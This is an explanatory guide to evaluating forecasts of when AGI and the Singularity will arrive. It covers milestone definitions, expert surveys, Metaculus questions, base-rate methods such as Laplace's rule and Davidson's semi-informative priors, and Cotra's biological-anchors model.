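# How to judge forecasts of when AGI and the Singularity will arrive

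## What an AGI or Singularity forecast claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. Researchers disagree about when either will arrive, and some doubt that either will. In discussions of AI, a "timeline" is a forecast of when such a milestone will arrive. It can range from a single year to a probability for every year of the century.

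The idea of a machine with general intelligence is as old as the field, but the name is newer. Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, dates his own coining of it to about twenty years ago, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in print in 1997. Much of the argument over dates now takes place in public, on a handful of sites:

- r/singularity, a forum on Reddit where users post AI news and trade predicted years;
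- Hacker News, the discussion site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, which programmers and founders read;
- LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, home to many long technical posts on timelines;
- the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time;
- Metaculus, a forecasting platform where users enter probabilities on set questions and the site combines them.

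On the four discussion sites, a poster can name a year without specifying anything else. Metaculus attaches resolution criteria to each question, which are written conditions for deciding whether a forecast came true. These criteria matter because people who name the same year often have quite different events in mind.

### The milestones

The automated coder is the narrowest of the common milestones. It is an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company in place of its staff. The superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing which experiments to run, and can do it faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Neither needs to be good at law or nursing. Forecasters care about these milestones because an AI that does AI research might speed up all later progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project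 published in April 2025, depends on that speedup. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario as going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027.

AGI is a broader term, and forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) requires only that AI surpass human cognitive performance across "a meaningful range of tasks", which existing systems have arguably already done. According to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*, leaked OpenAI documents set the threshold at a system able to generate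 at least $100 billion in profits, which depends on prices and competitors as well as the system's capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called AGI "not a super useful term".

Researchers who run surveys have tried to avoid the term "AGI". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those tasks include wiring a house and performing surgery, so HLMI is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. They also asked about full automation of labor, which is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work that requires being human, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible,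 whether or not anyone adopts it.

Even HLMI, the careful label, has changed meaning. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI to mean AI that beats people at every cognitive task, leaving out the physical tasks in the survey's definition. The forecasters in that exercise gave a median of 2030 for this narrower version.

Superintelligence, the highest milestone, is AI far better than the best people at practically every cognitive task. Forecasters may place it months after AGI if they expect AI to improve itself quickly, or decades after if they expect physical experiments, factories and power supply to limit the pace of progress.

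### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The oldest idea behind the word "Singularity" is that machines could design better machines, which could then design better ones still. In a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do better again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't depend on when this happens. It would fail if AI took over AI research and progress continued at roughly the same speed as before, for example because each further improvement had become harder to find.

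Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the Singularity as a limit on prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that the models people use to foresee the future will stop working once minds greater than human ones drive events. He expected such minds to arrive between 2005 and 2030. A forecast of the Singularity in Vinge's sense can only concern when that limit comes, not what daily life will be like afterward.

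The popular date of 2045 for the Singularity comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extended growth curves for computing power to predict that people would merge with their machines, after which most intelligence would be nonbiological. He predicted that human-level AI would come earlier, in 2029. A post titled "Singularity by 2045" may refer to this merger, to Good's feedback process, or only to the world becoming very strange by then.

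How soon a Singularity would follow AGI is a separate forecast from when AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a version of Good's argument, which holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Asked more directly about the two years after HLMI, the median respondent from the same population gave only a 20% chance to a dramatic acceleration of global technology and 10% to AI vastly better than people at all professions. For the thirty years after HLMI, those figures rose to 80% and 60%. Someone who writes "human-level AI in 2029, Singularity in 2031" has made two claims, and the second needs its own evidence.

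### Medians, intervals and conditions

When a forecaster gives only one year, it is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. A forecaster whose median is 2034 is therefore not predicting that AGI will arrive that year, and would not be proved wrong if it still hadn't arrived in 2035. To see what the forecaster believes, we need the cumulative probabilities, which give the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of each year. The two invented forecasters below would both appear in a headline as "AGI by 2034".

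| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 30% |
| 2034 | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 90% | 62% |
| 2060 | 99% | 80% |

An 80% interval shows how spread out a forecast is. It runs from the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived to the year by which it has a 90% chance. A's interval runs from 2030 to 2040. B's starts before 2028 and ends after 2060, if it ends at all, because B gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive after 2060 or never. B also gives AGI ten times the chance that A does of arriving by 2028, so B's forecast is far more alarming to a government deciding whether to prepare by then. If 2040 passes without AGI, A will have been seriously wrong and B only slightly.

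Headlines about real forecasts leave out the same information. The aggregate forecast in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but 2047 is the year people quote.

Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true. The 2047 figure assumes that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a forecaster who thinks a great war or a long halt to research is likely should expect a later date. The median of 2050 from LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has a stronger condition. It applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI has arrived, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the experts gave this an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and its unconditional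 median is some years later. This calculation is rough because each number is already a median over many respondents.

### How far the definition moves the date

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, random subsets received different questions. Those asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked when all occupations would be fully automatable gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

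The 69-year gap between those two events is strange because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complex task, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well as in 2023, and they write that they do not know what accounts for it. They do suggest some possible causes. Only the task question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. The occupation question came at the end of a series in which respondents had already thought about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular job that is hard to automate may well lead respondents to give a later date.

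Both questions gave respondents the same instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the definitions do not differ on that point. The questionnaire therefore does not fit the neater explanation from Sarma and colleagues, that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted their text under human direction. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction.

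Depending on the definition, a writer can cite 2047 to make AI researchers sound bold or 2116 to make them sound cautious, and quote the same survey correctly either way. Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question matters. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when researchers named years for given probabilities, and 34 years away when they named probabilities for given years. It is sensible to treat the year as uncertain by decades, and to distrust any argument that depends on the difference between 2047 and, say, 2040.

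Forecasts on Metaculus differ similarly between two questions that both have "general" in the title. The "weakly general" AI must pass a modest form of the Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from person), do well on a test of language understanding and on school mathematics, and learn an old Atari video game. The "general" AI must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions across many subjects, write programs, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. In March 2023, Metaculus users expected the weak version in a little over two years and the full one in about ten, according to the LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023).

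Christopher King, a commenter under that post, then noticed a third Metaculus question, on the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Its community forecast was 42.6 months. Superintelligence should not come before general AI, so getting from weakly general AI to superintelligence must take at least as long as getting from weakly general AI to general AI. But Metaculus's users had forecast around eight years, or 96 months, for general AI, more than twice their forecast for superintelligence. Another commenter blamed the questions' differing criteria, and King replied that the criteria still imply the same order.

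King's point is strong but not a proof, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and a different crowd answers each question. But a mismatch this large suggests that many users answered each question without considering what their answers implied together. Anyone can run the same check on a forecaster who gives dates for several milestones by putting the dates in order and seeing whether the gaps make sense.

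Forecasters who give different dates may also be predicting different events. Lee lists three forecasts from 2026. The State of AI Report predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it. Two members of the AI Futures Project give medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder. LEAP's experts give 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee rightly declines to rank the three forecasts.

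One way to compare forecasts that define AGI differently is to convert them to a common definition. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) places fifteen forecasters on one chart using the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Its author admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The chart is useful for seeing who predicts early or late dates, but less useful for differences of a year or two.

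Differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues stress that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on a definition settles disputes about what the term means, but leaves disputes about the evidence.

### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, appeared on 8 October 2026 with nine forecasts for the following year. Most name an event that an outsider could look up, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents. The full text of the last entry in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is "AGI 2027," which does not specify what event would count as the arrival of AGI.

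Benaich's team grades its forecasts in public each year. State of AI Report (2026), its page about grading, requires every prediction to have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The forecast "AGI 2027." names an event but doesn't define it, so it has no threshold. Its deadline is also loose, because the team's forecasts cover the twelve months from October 2026 and 2027 ends almost three months after that period.

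Readers fill in such a blank themselves. A Hong Kong article on the report, etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, turned the two words into a highly confident prediction that AI surpassing the broad range of human intelligence will emerge in 2027. In his more restrained launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) highlights three of the nine forecasts but not this one, and writes that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "remains to be demonstrated".

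A version that somebody could score might look like this:

> There is a 30% probability that by 31 December 2027 at least one AI system will be able to pass the following test in 40 out of 50 computer-based occupations. Given a random set of real assignments, it must complete nine in ten at least as well as an experienced professional, faster and at lower cost, with no human help after the initial brief. The forecast is void if a government order or a joint pause stops the leading companies from training new models for more than six months before that date. Three named judges with no stake in an AI company or in Air Street Capital will decide by 31 March 2028 whether the forecast came true. If nobody has run such a test, they will score it as false.

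The milestone puts numbers on FutureSearch's definition. "Most" cognitive labor means 40 of 50 occupations, and "automatable" is measured by a success rate on assignments. Choosing other numbers would change the odds. For example, the probability should be lower if the system had to beat the top tenth of professionals, and higher if it could get help from a supervisor every hour. The milestone excludes physical work, so meeting it would not show that the system could wire a house.

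The 30% is a placeholder, because Benaich's team published no probability and nobody else can supply one on its behalf. If the team had given 95%, a failed forecast would count heavily against its judgement. At 30%, the team would have considered failure the more likely outcome, and only a run of similar forecasts would show whether about three in ten came true.

The condition allows for a pause in research, which is a real possibility. Benaich describes research pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026, and calls from within the leading companies to slow down. But the condition also protects the forecaster from being wrong if a pause happens. A bolder forecast would drop the condition and lower the probability to account for a pause. The team also grades its own predictions, and warns readers to treat its "partial" verdicts with suspicion. Because the claim is so contested, it is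 worth using outside judges and setting a rule for what happens if the evidence never appears.

Lee concludes that nobody will learn anything from the forecast "AGI 2027." without a definition of AGI, whether it turns out right or wrong. Lee considers two defences of leaving the definition out. The first is that the forecast may be closer to a declaration than a measurement, in which case it shouldn't be scored. The second is that people disagree about what AGI is, so choosing a definition may settle the answer in advance, and giving none could be more honest. This second defence has some force, because a strict definition gives late dates and a loose one lets people announce that AGI is already here. But a forecaster worried about this can publish two definitions with a probability for each.

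A forecast that defines AGI oddly is easier to judge than one that doesn't define it at all. *2025 in AI predictions*, a round-up of forecasts that had come due, includes a bet by the programmer Victor Taelin that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. By AGI he meant an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) as competently as he could. Hardly anyone else would call that AGI, but it was clear enough for the round-up to rate the forecast simply "false". The round-up rated Elon Musk's statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" "mostly false", and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate.

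Predictions of what AI will *not* do have the same problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The outcome was more ambiguous than it first seemed, when a burst of machine-proved theorems appeared to have clearly refuted the prediction.

### Hype in both directions

Hype is a claim stated with more confidence than its evidence supports, whether the claim is that AGI is near or that it is far. "AGI 2027" is an example. Lee finds ample evidence in the report that AI is advancing fast, but none that connects this speed to AGI in 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, is just as categorical in the other direction. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he writes, "We won’t get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)". He may well be right, and he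 gives reasons for doubting today's systems. But his prediction includes no probability, and his reasons are grounds for thinking AGI unlikely by then, not for ruling it out.

By the same definition, a 10% chance of AGI by 2027 is not hype if the evidence supports 10%, while near-certainty that AGI won't arrive before 2060 would need very strong evidence. Readers who remember many failed promises about AI tend to check only the early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts for the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments), the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Over that period, a reader who discounted every fast forecast as hype would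 have been less accurate. However, Todd was scoring forecasts of AI's progress, not of the date of AGI, which remains open.

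## Starting from past predictions and base rates

While the date of AGI is unknown, nobody can tell from results which forecasters are good at predicting it. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Readers judging a new prediction therefore need another source for a starting estimate, usually a base rate, which is how often comparable events happened or comparable predictions came true in the past.

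It helps to set this estimate before reading the news. Suppose a new result is four times as likely if AGI is less than five years away as it is otherwise. Someone who began at 5% should go up to about 17%, and someone who began at 40% to about 73%. Both have reacted correctly, and they disagree only because they started from different estimates.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) illustrates a starting estimate with an imaginary person who has been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what chance this person should give AGI by 2036.

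### The record of old predictions

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts to read them in context, dates it to 1960. Simon's forecast was about what machines would be able to do, and it was wrong on either date. He wasn't predicting the end of human jobs, because in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving.

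I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, moved his predicted date later. In 1962 he guessed 1978, sixteen years away. By 1970 he guessed about 1994, twenty-four years away, give or take ten years.

Some of the worst examples of overoptimism are doubtful. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Not everyone in the field was optimistic, either. Muehlhauser notes that in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level systems within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty. The commercial AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow "expert systems" and produced few predictions of when human-level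 AI would arrive.

Vinge's 1993 essay is more careful than most. He wrote only that he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030, and he gave calendar years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge's range has not yet ended and Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 have not arrived, so only Simon, of the three best-known forecasters, has clearly been wrong.

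### What Armstrong and Sotala counted

Famous quotations are a poor sample, because people remember the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered from the literature. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year, using the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, if there was one, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

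The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But the waits, measured from the year of each prediction, clustered around twenty years, although only about a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead (21 of the 62 that the paper counted as expert, or 34%, and 13 of the other 33, or 39%). One cynical explanation for the clustering is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work look important and late enough that nobody will check the prediction during the researcher's career.

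Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death.

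A looser version of the law is that people place the event within their own lifetime. This is harder to test, because a 35-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years fits it even without fearing death. But older forecasters have less time left to live, so under either version they should predict shorter waits. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a version of the same collection edited by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017).

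The paper's conclusion that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. Some people, including Kurzweil and Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and said it came from a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

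Armstrong then recounted the predictions with the forecasters sorted by field, using AI Impacts' categories:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The predictions still cluster, but less tightly, since it now takes a wider band of years to include about a third of them.

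A deeper problem is how people got into the collection. AI Impacts cut it from 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and some data that seemed to come from a biased search. Even then, the public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 entries to three sources: five early AI scientists, 18 futurists from a close-knit circle that formed in the 1990s, and 23 people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A different search might not have found the same pattern. The twenty-year cluster is a reason to ask forecasters for their arguments, but it is too weak to count against a forecast supported by an argument.

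### Why past failures don't show that the next forecast will fail

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found that the range of times these predictions gave until AI's arrival was distributed about the same way as in the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed predictions are a biased sample, because predictions that AI will arrive soon are the first to be tested.

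For example, suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two thirds of the twenty-year ones and one third of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. So if forecasters' habits never change, the failed predictions should have shorter timelines, on average, than the full set. When the two sets look alike, as they did to Armstrong and Sotala, the later predictions probably differ from the earlier ones.

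AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000, and found that they gave similar waits until AGI. This is some evidence that forecasters weren't learning from events, but not strong evidence, because repeating the same wait can be reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI has a fixed 3.4% chance of arriving each year should predict a median wait of twenty years, and should repeat that prediction every year until AGI arrives.

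The failed predictions are also weak evidence of how far away AGI is, because until an invention arrives, every prediction of it that has come due is wrong. This was true of powered flight until the first aeroplane flew. We would therefore see a success rate of zero whether AGI were a year or a century away. The failures do show that the forecasters who confidently named early dates were overconfident. Otherwise they show only that AGI has not arrived yet, and it is simpler to start from that fact directly.

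### The duration rule

In 2020, a forecaster on LessWrong used a rule based only on how long people have already waited for an event. After T years without the event, the rule gives a 25% chance that it will arrive within the next T/3 years, a 50% chance within the next T years, and a 75% chance within the next 3T years.

To derive the rule, assume that AGI will arrive eventually, and that we are looking from no special point in the wait. The fraction of the wait that has already passed, f, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed, the whole wait lasts T/f years. More than w years remain only if f is less than T/(T + w), and because f is uniform, the chance of that is also T/(T + w):

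> P(more than w years remain) = T / (T + w)

Setting this to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives w = T/3, T and 3T. The forecaster counted T from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. The table also shows the result for 2026, and for a count starting in 2012, around when the current wave of machine learning began.

| Clock starts | Calculated in | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
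|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2020 | 21 years (2041) | 64 years (2084) | 192 years (2212) |
| 1956 | 2026 | 23 years (2049) | 70 years (2096) | 210 years (2236) |
| 2012 | 2026 | 5 years (2031) | 14 years (2040) | 42 years (2068) |

Between 2020 and 2026 the rule's median date for AGI moved twelve years later, even though AI improved enormously, because the rule depends only on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Changing the start date from 1956 to 2012 makes the median 56 years earlier. The later start date is hard to defend as neutral, because choosing it assumes that earlier research doesn't count. The resulting estimate covers only how long the current approach will take if it works.

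The assumption that we are at no special point in the wait for AGI is also doubtful. Far more people now work on AI and ask when AGI will arrive than in 1970. If interest keeps growing until it arrives, most people who ever ask the question will ask it late in the wait.

Measuring the wait in research effort instead of years makes a similar difference. Suppose the total effort ever put into AI doubles every ten years. The rule then gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by the time that total next doubles, which means within ten years instead of seventy.

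### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For AGI, each year is a trial and every year so far has been a failure. After n failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

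> m / (n + m + 1)

Davidson takes 1956 as the start, which gives 64 failed years by 2020. The chance of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036 is then 16/81, or about 20%. The duration rule gives almost the same result, 16/80, because both rules use only the time elapsed. In 2026, with 70 failed years and ten years left until 2036, both rules give about 12%.

Davidson doesn't trust the 20%, because the rule's starting odds are too high. In 1956, before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have believed that, since very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The estimate starts so high that it is still too high after 64 failures. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. The chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99% if each trial is a month and falls to 83% if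 each is two years.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution is to choose the chance of success in the first year by looking at comparable projects. If that chance is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his method the chance for the next year, after n failures, is 1/(N + n). The chance of AGI within the next m years is

> m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

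With N = 300, sixty-four years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 on these grounds must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures so far don't justify such a low figure by themselves.

The choice of N depends on the reference class, the set of past projects that AGI most resembles. One of Davidson's classes is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven examples with a median completion time of 75 years, which would put N at about 76 by his formula. But the list leaves out projects that nobody has completed, such as commercial fusion power, so N should probably be higher. Davidson also considers technologies that transformed work and society, which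 are rare. He settles on a range of 100 to 1,000 for N and calls all of his arguments for it "fairly weak".

The other difficulty is the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1960, so it is odd to give the two years equal chances. Davidson's answer is to change the unit. In one version, each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total number of researcher-years that have gone into AI. In another, it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. A year of fast growth then contains many trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises:

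| Unit of trial | N = 1,000 | N = 300 | N = 100 | N = 100, clock starts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(N is the value for calendar years, which Davidson converts for the other units.)

His overall estimate blends the three units and leaves some weight on AGI being impossible. He set these weights by intuition. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

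Changing the unit allows for growth in the inputs, but each trial still has the same unknown chance of success. If AGI requires several steps in order, the chance should be close to zero at first and rise later. Davidson tried some models of this kind and found that after a few decades their yearly chances of AGI were within a factor of two of his own. The method is also too imprecise to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI, so it can't help settle whether the standard should be the average professional or the top tenth.

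For a forecast made in 2026, around 10% is a reasonable starting probability for AGI by 2036, and anything from 2% to 25% is defensible. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can already do, so forecasters can use that knowledge to adjust this figure. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. After five more years of progress, it may well make them too low.

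## Extending a measured trend to a date

Most detailed timelines start from the current state of AI, which Davidson left out. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computation that goes into training a system or the length of the tasks it can finish. The forecaster then decides what level would amount to the milestone and works out when the trend will get there. If the quantity doubles at a constant rate, the calculation is short:

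> time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current value)

Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, because the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3. People who extend the same trend can predict dates years apart because they disagree about how fast it is growing and what level it must reach.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out her model, which has four parts:

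1. **Computation needed.** Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, so Cotra compared the task with biology. Her "anchors" were the computation performed over the whole of evolution, the computation in one human lifetime, the processing power of the brain, and the amount of information in the human genome. All of them rely on an estimate of how many operations a brain performs per second. The result is a wide probability distribution, not a single figure.
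2. **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods achieve the same result with less computation. Cotra assumed that the amount needed would halve every two to three and a half years.
3. **Hardware price.** She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years.
4. **Spending.** She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040. In the long run she capped it at 1% of the largest country's GDP.

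Multiplying each year's spending by the computation a dollar buys gives the largest training run somebody could pay for that year. The probability by that year is the share of the distribution that falls within this budget, after allowing for algorithmic progress. Cotra's best guess was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Cotra's model estimates when someone could afford the computation, which may not be when the system is built. She thought the model would give too high a probability in the first few years, because a shortage of data or testing could delay a project, and too low a probability late in the century, because researchers might have found another route by then. She took the output as a rough forecast for the decades in between, and gave 2050 as her median.

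In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had corrected her estimate of the price of computation. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity rather than the third she had assumed. Multiplied together, these corrections give six to thirteen times as much computation per dollar.

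### The same model with other inputs

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks. Some of the questions closely matched the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left Cotra's distribution of the computation needed unchanged.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
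|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median for transformative AI | 2050, later 2040 | about 2090 |

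Cheaper hardware and higher spending together multiply the affordable computation by about 250 every decade on Cotra's figures, and by about 12 on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though their question covered only image recognition, but not by enough to make up for the slower growth in computation. Their most aggressive inputs gave a median date of about 2065, and their most conservative ones gave a median after 2100.

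Forecasters in this tournament also estimated directly when a single system would meet most of the criteria in Metaculus's "general" AI question, with a difficult Atari game in place of the robot assembly. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports these direct forecasts separately from the outputs of Cotra's model, though the two are easy to confuse.

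The superforecasters also did not believe the date of 2090 that their inputs produced. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was under 4%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey used a stricter definition of transformative AI, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They may also have doubted the model itself, or its estimate of the computation needed.

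Their inputs did not hold up well either. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, but by mid-2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, already estimated a higher figure. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was still far above the largest known run. This counts against the forecast of slow spending, and so against 2090, but it is not evidence about whether Cotra's biological comparisons, on which the rest of the model depends, are sound.

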